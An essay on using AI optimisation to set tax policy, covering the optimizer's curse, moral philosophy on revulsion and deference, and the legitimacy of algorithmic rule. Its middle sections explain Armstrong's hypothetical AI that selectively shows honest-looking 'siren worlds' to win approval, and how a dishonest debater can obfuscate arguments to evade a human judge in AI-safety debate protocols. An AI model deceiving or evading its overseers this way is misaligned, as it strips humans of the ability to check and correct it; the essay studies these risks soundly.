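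Mathematicians who receive a proof from a machine are in a better position. In August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents its model Astra's results on long-standing open problems. Quartz (2026) reported that the 249-page manuscript came with complete proofs in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. A proof that only people can check gives less assurance. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems that February, it wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness in such work is hard to establish without expert review.

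People still have to read a theorem's formal statement and decide whether it is the one they wanted, and experts can usually agree on that. But experts have no formal statement of a good tax to compare with the objective, so even a perfect proof settles less in policy than in mathematics.

Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it tried without reaching a solution. That number matters for judging how capable the model is, but it doesn't affect whether the ten theorems are true, because a valid proof stays valid however many attempts failed. The estimated benefit of a policy, however, deserves less trust the more policies the machine compared.

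### Why the winner disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate tends to be worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Let μᵢ be the true value of option i, and let the machine's estimate be Vᵢ = μᵢ plus an error that averages zero. Call the option with the highest estimate w and the truly best option b. Then, on average,

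E[V_w] ≥ E[V_b] = μ_b ≥ E[μ_w].

The inequality on the left holds because the machine chose w, so w's estimate was at least as high as b's. The equality holds because b is the best option whatever its estimate, so the error in that estimate averages zero. The last step holds because no option is truly better than b. Therefore w's average estimate is at least as high as its average true value, and strictly higher if errors ever change the choice.

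The size of the gap depends on the number of options. If all of them are equally good and their errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the machine overestimates the winner by these amounts:

| Options compared | Average overestimate, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |
| 2 billion | 6.2 |

Going from a hundred options to a million only doubles the overestimate. The overestimate is also smaller if the options' errors are correlated, as they are when one model scores all the tax schedules. At a correlation of 0.75, each figure in the table falls by half.

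Real differences between the options also reduce the overestimate. With two equally good options, it averages 0.56 standard deviations, but it falls to 0.21 if one option is better by two standard deviations and to 0.01 if it is better by four. Smith and Winkler simulated this effect but got some of the numbers wrong. In their 2007 correction, they attributed the mistakes to an error in the simulation and confirmed that the overestimate still shrinks as the options' true values move apart.

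### Correcting the estimate

The remedy that Smith and Winkler propose, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism", is to move each estimate towards what one would have expected before the analysis. If the true values of the candidate policies have mean m and standard deviation τ, and the errors have standard deviation σ, the corrected estimate is

m + k(V − m), where k = τ² / (τ² + σ²).

Suppose a machine estimates the gains from a million tax schedules. Their true gains over the present system average zero, with a standard deviation of $5 billion, and the model's errors have a standard deviation of $10 billion. The estimates then have a standard deviation of about $11.2 billion, and the highest will be about $54 billion. True differences between schedules account for only 25/125, or 0.2, of the variance in the estimates, so the expected true gain from the top schedule is about $11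 billion. That schedule is still probably better than the present system, but about four-fifths of its estimated gain is error.

A better model would help more than a wider search. If the machine scored a billion schedules instead of a million, the winner's expected true gain would rise from $11 billion to less than $14 billion. Halving the model's errors instead would raise it to $17 billion, although the gain the model predicts would fall to $34 billion.

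The correction leaves the ranking unchanged when all the errors are equally large. But a startling policy is likely to have a larger error, because it is less like anything the model's builders could observe. Suppose a familiar reform has an estimated gain of $12 billion with an error of $3 billion, and a strange one has an estimated gain of $30 billion with an error of $12 billion. The corrected gains are $8.8 billion and $4.4 billion, so the familiar reform is the better choice. The strange one still has a positive expected gain, and better evidence about it could reverse the order.

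An official could abuse this method by assuming that reforms rarely make much difference. With τ at $1 billion instead of $5 billion, the strange reform's corrected gain is only $0.2 billion. A hierarchical analysis limits the official's choice of τ by inferring it from the whole set of estimates. In the example, the estimates have a variance of 125, of which errors account for 100, leaving 25 for the true differences. Smith and Winkler used hierarchical methods, as did a similar paper a year later, according to one of its authors in the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). The analysis still requires a value for σ, and the best guide to it is the size of the model's past forecast errors.

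The correction also assumes that errors are normally distributed, and errors from a programming bug may not be. Suppose a bug adds $100 billion to the score of one schedule in 10,000. About 100 of the million schedules will have it, and the best of these will show a gain of about $128 billion, compared with $54 billion for the best of the rest. The winner therefore almost certainly has the bug, even though very few schedules do, and multiplying every estimate by 0.2 leaves it in first place. An implausibly high score is a reason to look for a bug, ideally by re-estimating the winner with an independently built model. If the new estimate's errors are unrelated to those of the first, it will be free of the winner's curse.

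### Policies that win by impressing the judge

When people judge the candidates directly, the search can exploit their weaknesses as well as the model's. Armstrong (2014), in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search*, imagines a malicious AI system that shows people possible futures and carries out the one they approve. It has to present each future honestly, but can choose which ones to present. It would pick a "siren world", which seems irresistible but contains suffering where people won't look.

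Armstrong then drops the assumption that the system is malicious. If siren worlds are possible, an unlimited search for the future that most impresses the inspectors can find them even if nobody intends harm. He thinks such a search would more often find "marketing worlds", which conceal no deliberate evil but are shaped entirely to impress. A society of puppets who announce all day that they are happy could score higher than a society of happy people, who don't. Adding an automated test before the human inspection wouldn't solve this, because the search would then favour futures that both pass the test and impress the inspectors.

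He suggests searching less hard. One could pick at random among all the options that seem acceptable, or consider only a few realistic ones. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures, which he thinks are probably too few to contain a marketing world.

In the tax example, the first remedy would have the government pick at random among the roughly 37,000 schedules with an estimated gain above $20 billion. Only about 100 of these have the bug, so the chance of picking a schedule with the bug falls from near certainty to about one in 370. But if there were no bug, the expected true gain from a random pick would be about $5 billion, compared with $11 billion for the top-scoring schedule. The government should therefore choose the top-scoring schedule if it trusts its model, but it has good reason to pick at random from this group if it suspects a serious hidden flaw.

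Armstrong's figure of 33 million is only a guess, because a safe number depends on how rare the deceptive options are. In the tax example, a million schedules were already too many. Critics commenting on his post also doubted that anyone could search through whole futures. The reply was that an AI system might one day show people a simulation of its plan for their approval. This is closer to a ministry rating computed tax packages by how much focus groups liked them.

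A search for what people like should produce recommendations that they like. If a recommendation repels everyone who sees it, the search probably didn't select it for its appeal, so Armstrong's argument gives less reason to distrust it than to distrust one that every focus group loves. The exception is a recommendation that repels people at first but becomes appealing with study. The siren world that Armstrong thinks would fool him looks "complicated, wrong and scary" at first, and wins him over as he studies it. A persuasive system could deliberately make a policy look strange to draw people in, so an official who has slowly come to accept a shocking policy should ask who supplied the arguments for it.

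### Letting two machines argue

A second machine that looks for faults in a calculation might help a judge who can't follow it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game in which two AI systems take turns making short statements about a question and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game, which would make telling the truth each system's best strategy.

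Irving and colleagues illustrate this kind of check with a count of prime numbers, but it also works for tax revenue. Suppose one system, Alice, claims that a tax schedule would raise $40 billion from 1,048,576 taxpayers, and another, Bob, disputes this. Alice has to state the revenue from each half of the taxpayers, and the judge checks that the two figures add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob picks a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 20 splits, only one taxpayer is in dispute, and the judge can work out that bill by hand. The judge therefore checks 20 additions and one tax bill instead of more than a million bills.

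In theory, debate can also handle two-level problems. Alice can prove without an opponent that a schedule meets certain limits by showing it to the judge. Debate also lets her defend the claim that a schedule meets its revenue target whatever avoidance scheme taxpayers use, because Bob has to name a scheme that would make the schedule miss that target. Irving and colleagues show that with more rounds, perfect players could settle any question in the class PSPACE. These are questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it would need an astronomical amount of time.

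*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a judge check a long calculation while reading very little. One debater, Alice, writes down the result of every elementary step, and the other, Bob, points to one he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's pointer and checks that step. For a yes-or-no question that takes s steps, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 binary digits, or 33 for a billion steps.

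This assumes that Bob can always find the wrong step. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how he might fail, a difficulty known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. A quick test convinces both systems that she is wrong. She then divides the possible factors into intervals and claims that no interval contains an actual factor. To win, Bob has to choose an interval that does, and nobody knows a fast way to find one. Alice could defend a tax schedule in the same way, by going through the types of company and claiming that none has a profitable loophole.

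Several protocols try to let people check calculations that are too large to follow. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a law, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Its protocol requires a fixed number of human judgements, however long the document is. But the AI systems have to be able to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check if they had the time.

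In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues propose a debate in which Bob, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each claim made by Alice, the prover, is to be true. Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. If neither can locate the flaw, Bob wins. Alice may therefore lose even with a correct argument, if small changes in her supporting claims would overturn the conclusion. The main theorem in an early version of the paper was wrong because of a badly chosen definition, which three of the researchers later found and fixed.

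*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of checks needed to expose a false conclusion depends on the structure of the argument. Suppose Alice's conclusion holds if most of the published studies support it, and she claims that two-thirds do. If the conclusion is false, at least a quarter of the studies she counts on don't support it, so Bob has at least a 25 per cent chance of exposing her by checking one at random. Ten random checks raise that chance to about 94 per cent. If she claims only 50 studies out of 99, one bad study is enough to overturn the result, and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The protocol therefore makes Alice lose if her argument is too fragile.

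The checks multiply when claims rest on further claims. With four layers of 99 studies, a complete check would cover 96 million items. If each layer has a two-thirds majority, a single run has at least a 1 in 256 chance of exposing a lie, and about 770 runs have a 95 per cent chance. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only question human judges and can't examine how they reach their answers.

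For taxes, this suggests using debate on claims with broad support, such as an elasticity that dozens of studies have estimated. Debate is poorly suited to showing that a schedule has no loophole, since a single counterexample refutes that claim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) suggest that systems might prove mathematical claims in Lean and debate the rest. In the subsidy example, the systems would use the multipliers to prove that 11 is the highest score, and would debate whether subsidies really produce 3 units of benefit per billion.

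Policy questions violate several assumptions behind these proofs. A debate has to end in something the judge can check, and Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden. Similarly, a judge can't check how many companies will leave the country after a tax rise until the rise takes effect. Their halving method also fails for simulations that involve chance, because Alice could choose a series of random outcomes that are each plausible but almost impossible in combination. The 2023 protocol can handle chance, but only if the full argument is written out.

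Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that two equally able systems, one of them truthful, may not be available. They show that a judge can question a single system instead in some cases, such as when the result would still hold despite a small share of wrong answers. A second system may also add little if it learned economics from the same data as the first, since neither will challenge a mistake they share.

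The judge may be the weakest part of a debate. In the 2018 theory, the judge never makes a mistake, but Irving and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They leave it to experiments to show whether debate can move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. One remedy they suggest is a majority vote of several judges. In a debate over whether people who care for a sick parent should pay more tax, a vote would decide which system wins, but the outvoted judges might still be right.

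## Whether revulsion is evidence, and whether correct advice must be followed

The carers' tax raises two questions, and answering one does not settle the other. The first, about knowledge, is whether revulsion at the tax is evidence against it. The second, about power, is whether a government would have to adopt the tax if the advice were correct. Someone may think that revulsion proves nothing and still deny that a computer has any right to set taxes. Someone else may trust revulsion and also believe that a government should obey an adviser that never makes mistakes.

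Suppose everyone pays 30 per cent of their income in tax, and a machine recommends raising the rate to 33 per cent for carers. The model predicts that few carers will emigrate or work less, because the parents they look after need them nearby, and that the revenue will pay for a small tax cut for everyone else. Assume these predictions are right.

### When revulsion counts as evidence

Revulsion is evidence against a recommendation only if people are more likely to feel it about a wrong recommendation than a sound one. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. If people recoil from 80 of the wrong ones and 180 of the 900 sound ones, a recommendation they recoil from has a 31 per cent chance of being wrong (80 out of 260), compared with 10 per cent overall. Their revulsion would be mistaken most of the time but would still justify a second look. If they recoiled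 from half of the wrong ones and half of the sound ones, the chance would stay at 10 per cent, so their revulsion would not be evidence.

Leon Kass, an American physician and bioethicist, argued in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), an essay against human cloning, that revulsion can be evidence that something is wrong. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. In crucial cases, however, he called it "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". Few people can fully explain their horror at incest or cannibalism, and Kass didn't think this made the horror suspect. An official who followed him would reject the carers' surcharge without waiting for an argument against it.

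Kass gives no way to recognise a crucial case. Martha Nussbaum objected in *Hiding from Humanity* (2004) that disgust has long supported contempt for minorities, and the people who felt it were just as sure of themselves. But Kass is right that people may react to a problem before they can name it. This matters for computed policy because an objective contains only what somebody managed to write down, and people may be reacting to something it omits.

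The philosopher Peter Singer argued against treating revulsion as evidence in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), drawing on experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene. In 2001 Greene and colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man into its path to save the same five. Dilemmas like the second produced more activity in brain regions associated with emotion. Singer argues that because humans evolved in small groups where violence happened at close range, pushing someone triggers an emotional reaction that pulling a switch does not. People would have this reaction whether or not pushing was worse, so he gives it no weight. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it explains a belief in a way that doesn't depend on the belief being true.

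In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2014), Greene later compared emotional reactions to the automatic settings on a camera, and argued that they work well in situations that evolution, culture or personal experience has prepared people for, and badly in unfamiliar ones. On this view, an official would ask what exactly sets off the revulsion. People know a great deal about caring for parents but very little about tax schedules, and the economist Thomas Schelling found that their reactions to tax schedules can contradict each other. In *Choice and Consequence* (1984), he described asking his students whether the tax reduction for having children should be larger for rich families than for poor ones. They thought this was outrageous. He then described the same tax code with families as the standard case and a surcharge for the childless, and asked whether the childless poor should pay as large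 a surcharge as the childless rich. They rejected this as well. The reduction and the surcharge are both the difference between what a childless household and a family pay at a given income, so the students had first wanted that difference to be no larger for the rich than for the poor, and then wanted it to be larger.

An official could try this on the carers' surcharge by describing it as a standard rate of 33 per cent with a discount for people who have nobody to look after. If the revulsion disappears, it was probably a reaction to the wording. If people are just as appalled, the debunker needs another explanation.

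Debunking arguments are also weaker than they seem. Selim Berker pointed out in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the brain scans don't show that physical closeness is morally irrelevant. Singer and Greene have to assume this, and the assumption is itself a moral intuition. A utilitarian objective also depends on the conviction that suffering is bad, which evolution presumably shaped too. Singer thinks reason independently supports this conviction, but someone who defends carers may say the same about fairness.

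### Revising principles and reversing the change

John Rawls offered a method that gives such reactions some weight but allows them to be revised. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he starts with judgements that people make confidently and in good conditions. He sets aside those they make when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. People then look for principles that explain the remaining judgements. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever they are less willing to keep, and continue until their principles and judgements agree. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

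An official using this method would wait for the shock to pass and then try to state what is wrong with the surcharge. The official might propose that the government shouldn't tax people more because they cannot escape. That principle would also rule out taxes on land, which many economists favour precisely because land can't move abroad. The official could give up land taxes or narrow the principle to people who cannot escape because of a duty to somebody else. The narrower version still rules out the surcharge, but it raises a question about parents of young children, who are in the same position. The method's weakness is that people who start with different convictions may reach different equilibria, and a consistent set of prejudices can also be in equilibrium.

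In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a test for bias in favor of whatever already exists. People who think that both raising and lowering some quantity would be bad need to explain why the present level happens to be the best. If they can't, they probably prefer it because it is familiar.

Here the quantity is the gap between the carers' rate and everyone else's, which is now zero. Many people who hate a surcharge of three points would welcome a discount of three points, so the test gives no reason to suspect them of bias. Others would oppose both, but they can defend zero on the ground that caring for a parent should not affect a person's tax. Most opponents of the height tax could give the same kind of answer. The test is therefore better at exposing a bias in favour of an arbitrary number, such as a 42.5 per cent top rate, than a bias in favour of zero.

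Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test, in which a chemical in the water supply will lower everyone's intelligence and a therapy raises it just enough to compensate. When the chemical later disappears, people who had opposed raising intelligence are asked whether they want to undo the therapy. To apply the test to the surcharge, suppose a mistake in the pension rules gives carers a bonus worth 3 per cent of their income, and the government adds three points to their tax to cancel it. Years later the bonus ends. If people wanted to keep the extra tax, their original objection would look like a dislike of change, but nearly everyone would want to repeal it.

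The objection to the surcharge therefore does well on the reversal test and would probably survive Rawls's method. The official still doesn't know how much weight to give it, but can calculate how much it would need to outweigh the surcharge's benefit. Suppose the surcharge improves the objective by the equivalent of £300 million a year and falls on 5 million carers. It stops being worthwhile if sparing each carer the unfairness is worth more than £60 a year, a figure many people would easily accept. If the gain were £300 billion, the figure would be £60,000, and the official would have reason to re-examine both the revulsion and the model that produced the estimate.

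### What "correct" means, and who could know

Advice can be correct in two senses. In the first, the machine has predicted the effects accurately and found the policy that scores best on its objective. The carers' surcharge is assumed to be correct in this sense. In the second, the policy is the right one after counting everything that matters, including fairness to carers. Someone who complains that the machine ignored fairness is denying that the advice is correct in the second sense.

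It is much harder to know that advice is correct in the second sense. Sarah McGrath explains why in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011). A person who knows nothing about meteorology can still check a forecaster's predictions against the weather. Nobody has a similar independent check on moral judgement, so people can only compare an adviser's moral views with their own. A machine that recommends something abhorrent fails this comparison, even if it is right.

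Carl Shulman, who studies the effects of advanced AI, is more hopeful. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested that researchers could train and test AI systems on questions with known answers, then apply the same methods to harder ones. For example, they could judge whether a newspaper article misleads people by checking its readers' beliefs against official statistics. Such tests could show that a system reasons carefully and doesn't distort facts to suit a party, but they would only indirectly support the system's view of how much carers' interests should count.

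Philosophers disagree about whether people should take a machine's word on moral questions, even if it were known to be right. Alison Hills argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) that a person who does so may know what is right but doesn't understand why. An official who deferred in this way couldn't say whether the surcharge should also apply to people who care for a disabled child, or give a reason to a carer who asked for one. David Enoch replies in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014) that when a decision might wrong other people, one should do whatever makes this less likely, which sometimes means deferring. Refusing would put one's own moral understanding ahead of their interests.

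Enoch has the stronger case when it comes to officials, because their mistakes can harm millions of other people. But his argument is about whose judgement an official should rely on, and it doesn't show that the machine or the official may impose that judgement on everyone else.

### The expert and the boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), David Estlund accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at identifying them, but he denies that this gives those people a right to rule. He calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. His answer to the expert is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly how much a patient should drink and still have no power to enforce it. Estlund thinks political power needs a justification that is acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable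 people can disagree about who the experts are.

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues that a society should first settle its fundamental values, then judge policies by those values and implement the best ones. If an AI system is better than people at finding such policies, it should have the power to choose them. He tests this proposal by imagining a "magical decision box" and considering five objections: people may need political activity to flourish, government may lose its legitimacy if they don't take part, machines are not moral beings, nobody could follow their reasoning, and it is unclear who would answer for their decisions. Sætra concludes that none of these objections defeats the proposal, provided that people keep control of society's direction and have ways to restrain the system and manage without it.

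Some older arguments against rule by experts lose force when the expert is a computer. Estlund worried that giving extra votes to educated people would favour the social groups they come from and build in their biases. Sætra classes this among the arguments that depend on experts being human, although he notes that algorithms often reproduce human bias. Either way, the objection is about error, so it would not apply to correct advice.

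Sætra's defence is weakest where it separates values, which people choose, from policies, which the machine chooses. The carers' surcharge counts as a policy because it is a means of raising welfare, yet people object to it because of their values, which they may discover only when they see the policy. Sætra concedes that technical issues are also political. In a podcast interview, Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, he suggested being wary of going "all out" on technocracy. His defence is perhaps more useful as a challenge to democrats. According to a University of Oslo summary, he thinks people who consider human involvement in politics important may need new and stronger arguments for it.

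### Reasons that people can follow

John Danaher argued in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in making them and understand how they were made. Algocracy means rule by algorithm. He argued that reliance on algorithms threatens both conditions, and doubted that either resisting such systems or adapting to them would fully work.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate its obligations to the public. The paper expresses doubt that an algorithm has such obligations in the relevant sense, and concludes that opponents of algocracy need a different foundation for their view. But a ministry that adopts an algorithm's advice still has obligations, so the argument matters most where no human official decides whether to follow the algorithm.

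In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that the powerful owe explanations to the whole political community, as well as to the people a decision affects. Reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine that power is being used legitimately and by those with proper authority. If officials use a computer to make decisions, they must be able to explain the part it plays.

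Lazar's duty doesn't require citizens to follow every step of a search. A ministry could meet it by publishing the objective, the predicted effects, a certificate that no other schedule scores higher, and the name of whoever approved the objective. It could easily do this for the carers' surcharge, so the duty doesn't rule the surcharge out, but it does give people the information they need to reject it.

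A harder case arises when people cannot understand the reasons for a recommendation. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes opacity, which better tools for inspecting AI systems might fix, from incomprehensibility, where people could see all the reasoning and still not follow it. Wisconsin's Supreme Court dealt with opacity in *State v. Loomis* (2016), when it allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, to inform sentences but not to determine them. COMPAS was a fairly simple statistical model that its developer kept secret. Judges could treat it as an adviser because they could also reach their own view of a defendant.

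Rost then imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with legal authority over a limited area, and assumes that it at least tries to fulfil its mandate. One defence of its authority comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Citizens would only need to assess the system's record, not understand the system, which is roughly how legislatures judge central banks. But a system that can reshape the economy and foresee how people will measure its success may leave them with no independent record to assess. To choose better measures, they would need to understand how those measures relate to what they value, and the system may understand this better than they do.

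This difficulty concerns whether people could detect an error, while Rost's other main objection concerns freedom. Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, and holds that people are dominated whenever someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that power is never used. On this view, even a benevolent and infallible system would dominate people who couldn't effectively contest or override it. Rost thinks we can't tell from existing theory what effective control would mean when one side is permanently so much more capable.

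Critics might say that Rost gets this result by applying democratic standards to something defined as beyond human understanding. Rost answers that the same standards produce mixed results when applied to central banks, the European Commission and other existing institutions. Rost also concedes that if the reasoning is merely opaque, better engineering could remove the problem of public justification. The reasoning behind a tax schedule that took ten billion steps to find may well be merely opaque, since the schedule's effects and purpose can still be simple to state.

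### A state that lets a machine set its taxes

Mökander and Schroeder designed their imagined tax system to leave error out of consideration. They assume that citizens broadly agree on reducing inequality, though they admit this is very unlikely.

The state gives the system detailed records of each person's income and wealth, and data on people's attitudes and behaviour. The system experiments on the same population that it taxes, so it doesn't have to rely on results from a trial elsewhere. It also puts each new tax policy into force automatically. Every financial transaction would have to be digital and linked to a national database, which isn't the case even in Sweden.

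Mökander and Schroeder raise three objections to this system. One is that it sacrifices other political values, such as individual freedom. This objection holds if "correct" means only that the system reduces inequality as efficiently as possible, but not if it means that the advice gives due weight to everything that matters, including freedom. The objection therefore applies only when the system's objective is incomplete, though incomplete objectives are very common.

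They also object that the system overrides citizens' sense of what they owe each other. Citizens may see their taxes as contributions to a common life, while the system treats citizens as sources of revenue whose reactions it must learn to manage. More accurate calculation can't answer this objection, because the objection is about the relationship between citizens and could apply even if their tax bills stayed the same. But it has limits. Mökander and Schroeder note that taxation is only one part of life, and people already pay taxes designed with their reactions in mind.

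Their last objection, and the most serious of the three, is that the system undermines people's standing as self-determining beings. Science is supposed to supply means and leave the ends to people, but a system that shapes taxpayers' preferences also shapes the ends. If the system won citizens over to the carers' surcharge, they would not have decided on it for themselves, even if it had been right all along.

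Mökander and Schroeder argue that ordinary safeguards could make these tensions worse, because efforts to make such systems fair, transparent and accountable rely on the same faith in calculation. Democratic approval helps, but they add that people in the minority may experience majority rule as another impersonal force.

Mökander and Schroeder concede that optimisation has the considerable benefit of requiring somebody to state the aims of policy explicitly and formally. Few citizens understand tax design, but anyone can argue about whether the tax system should aim for equal incomes or equal opportunities. Existing tax codes often hide such choices. Mökander and Schroeder describe an American system full of exemptions that lawmakers added to please their supporters, and many taxpayers suspect that everyone else is getting a better deal.

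An explicit objective can still be distorted. Mökander and Schroeder note that it is easier to keep good records of people's money than of their wellbeing, so a formal objective may favour whatever the records contain. One remedy is to avoid a single score. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which tests its approach with evidence from Thailand, keeps competing values separate and shows people the trade-offs between them. It claims its system outperforms traditional methods, but says this doesn't automatically make rule by algorithm legitimate.

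### Advice that is hard to ignore

Shulman's case for AI advisers doesn't require giving them formal power. He told 80,000 Hours that trustworthy advice could have prevented much of the damage from COVID-19, which he puts at more than $10 trillion. Local officials in Wuhan may have held back bad news to protect their careers. If everyone had known what an honest AI system recommended, those officials could have followed that advice without fear of blame. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control botched its test and kept others from testing. An adviser that the president trusted could have shown him how much harm the delay would do. Politicians could also have cited the advice when they paid for vaccines that might not work. Those who ignored it would have looked much worse to voters if things then went wrong.

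All this depends on whether people can tell that an adviser is honest. Shulman proposed that computer scientists from rival parties each train a system to make accurate predictions, or inspect an existing one, and compare the answers. If systems from every party, country and religion agree, a voter with no technical knowledge has good reason to believe them. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that many people distrust sources with excellent records, and that politics is a struggle for power as well as a search for answers. Shulman replied that leaders who want results could use the advice without convincing everyone, and that even 5 per cent of voters could decide elections if they took it seriously. He acknowledged that some people would prefer AI systems that protect their political or religious beliefs from contrary evidence.

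The pandemic suits his argument because almost everyone wanted it to end. But even if rival parties built ten systems that all correctly predicted the effects of the carers' surcharge, this would not show that the surcharge is fair. Making advice politically hard to defy is also dangerous, because voters who hear only that a minister rejected the best policy may punish the minister for disagreeing with an objective that they would have rejected too. An adviser could reduce this danger by publishing its predictions separately from its recommendation, so that a minister can accept the predictions and argue against the recommendation.

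In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that leaders may expect to dislike an AI system's advice even when it is correct, and may follow only the parts that appeal to them. They note that officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts, but often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology. They also fear that society will ignore important truths uncovered by AI-driven research, partly because people who have learned to distrust persuasive machines may dismiss good arguments along with bad ones.

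A leader who follows advice only when it matches his own opinion does what he would have done anyway, with more confidence. Following only the part of a package he likes can be even worse. Suppose a machine recommends ending a tax exemption for food, which raises £10 billion, and giving £6 billion of that to poor households. If the leader makes the payments but keeps the exemption, he has £6 billion of unfunded spending. If he ends the exemption but skips the payments, poor households pay more for food. The machine recommended neither policy, and either could be worse than doing nothing.

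MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building trust in AI advice early and deciding in advance what character the advisers should have. An adviser could flatter a politician's existing views or encourage the politician to question them. An adviser that encourages questioning would be more useful to an official facing an abhorrent recommendation, as long as it also questions the recommendation.

### Which objections survive correct advice

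If people somehow knew that a machine's advice was right after counting everything that matters, they could drop their complaints about biased experts, omitted values and records that nobody can verify. Revulsion would no longer be evidence against the policy either. At most, it would be a harm the policy causes, since people are worse off living under a tax they find repulsive, and correct advice would already reflect that harm.

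Estlund's objection and the objections from domination and self-determination would still apply however accurate the recommendations were, because they concern who decides. Lazar's duty of explanation would still apply in part. Citizens would no longer need an explanation to catch mistakes, but they would still need one to see that whoever imposed the policy had the authority to do so.

These objections count much more heavily against a machine that sets taxes than against one that recommends them. If a legislature can reject the surcharge, or adopt it and later repeal it, the machine provides expert advice and the legislature still decides. Mökander and Schroeder's self-adjusting system removes that choice. An advisory system might also remove it if legislators approved every proposal because they had lost the ability to judge them. Rost warns of a similar drift, in which each new grant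 of power is democratic and sensible but the grants together leave human institutions with little to do.

None of the surviving objections is a reason to think the advice is bad. A legislature may have the right to refuse correct advice and still do wrong by refusing it, just as a patient may have the right to refuse life-saving treatment. Unlike the patient's refusal, though, the legislature's mostly harms other people. If it rejects a correct recommendation for a tax reform worth £300 million a year, each member of the public loses a few pounds a year. Rejecting correct advice about a pandemic could kill many thousands of people, and Enoch's argument for deferring would then be very hard to resist.

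## Simulated economies in which a machine sets the taxes

The state that Mökander and Schroeder imagine tests its tax policies on its own citizens, who are harmed when an experiment fails. A simulation instead tests them on computer programs that work, earn and pay tax. The best-known example is the AI Economist, which researchers at Salesforce, a software company, built with a colleague at Harvard. Zheng, Trott and colleagues described the original version in *The AI Economist* (2020) and a revised one in *The AI Economist* (2021). The revised system taxed middle incomes more heavily than high ones, and its developers could not offer an intuitive reason.

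### How the workers and the planner learn

The simulated world is a grid on which wood and stone appear. Four or ten workers gather these materials, trade them for coins and build houses. A house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. Each run has ten tax years of 100 steps. At the start of each year, a program called the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets, in steps of five points from 0 to 100 per cent, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules. At the end of the year, the workers share the tax revenue equally.

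The workers learn by trial and error to increase their own wellbeing, which rises with coins and falls with effort. If a worker with 200 coins builds a house that pays 10 more, the money adds 2.9 units of wellbeing and the effort takes away 2.1. A 50 per cent tax reduces the gain from the money to less than 2 units, so she is better off resting. Workers with little building skill learned to stop building and sell materials to skilled builders instead.

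The planner also learns by trial and error. It can observe incomes and prices but not skills, the same restriction Mirrlees placed on the government. Training both sides at once is difficult because a novice worker who meets a high tax may learn to do nothing, and the planner would then adapt to behaviour that no experienced worker would show. The workers therefore train first without taxes. Taxes begin in a second phase, which lasts a billion steps. At first, the planner can charge no more than 10 per cent and sets rates largely at random, so that the workers learn to respond to many schedules before the planner starts optimising.

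One of the planner's two objectives is equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is the Gini index reversed and scaled to run from 0 to 1. If four workers end up with 10, 20, 30 and 140 coins, equality is one third and the score is 200 × 1/3, or about 67. If a tax left them with 30, 40, 40 and 70 coins instead, the total would fall to 180 but equality would rise to 0.78, so the score would be 140. This objective ignores effort, so a tax schedule that exhausted everyone could still score well.

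The other objective adds up the workers' wellbeing, which effort reduces, and gives more weight to workers with fewer coins. Zheng and colleagues call it utilitarian, although its weights are unequal.

### Matching the formula, then beating it

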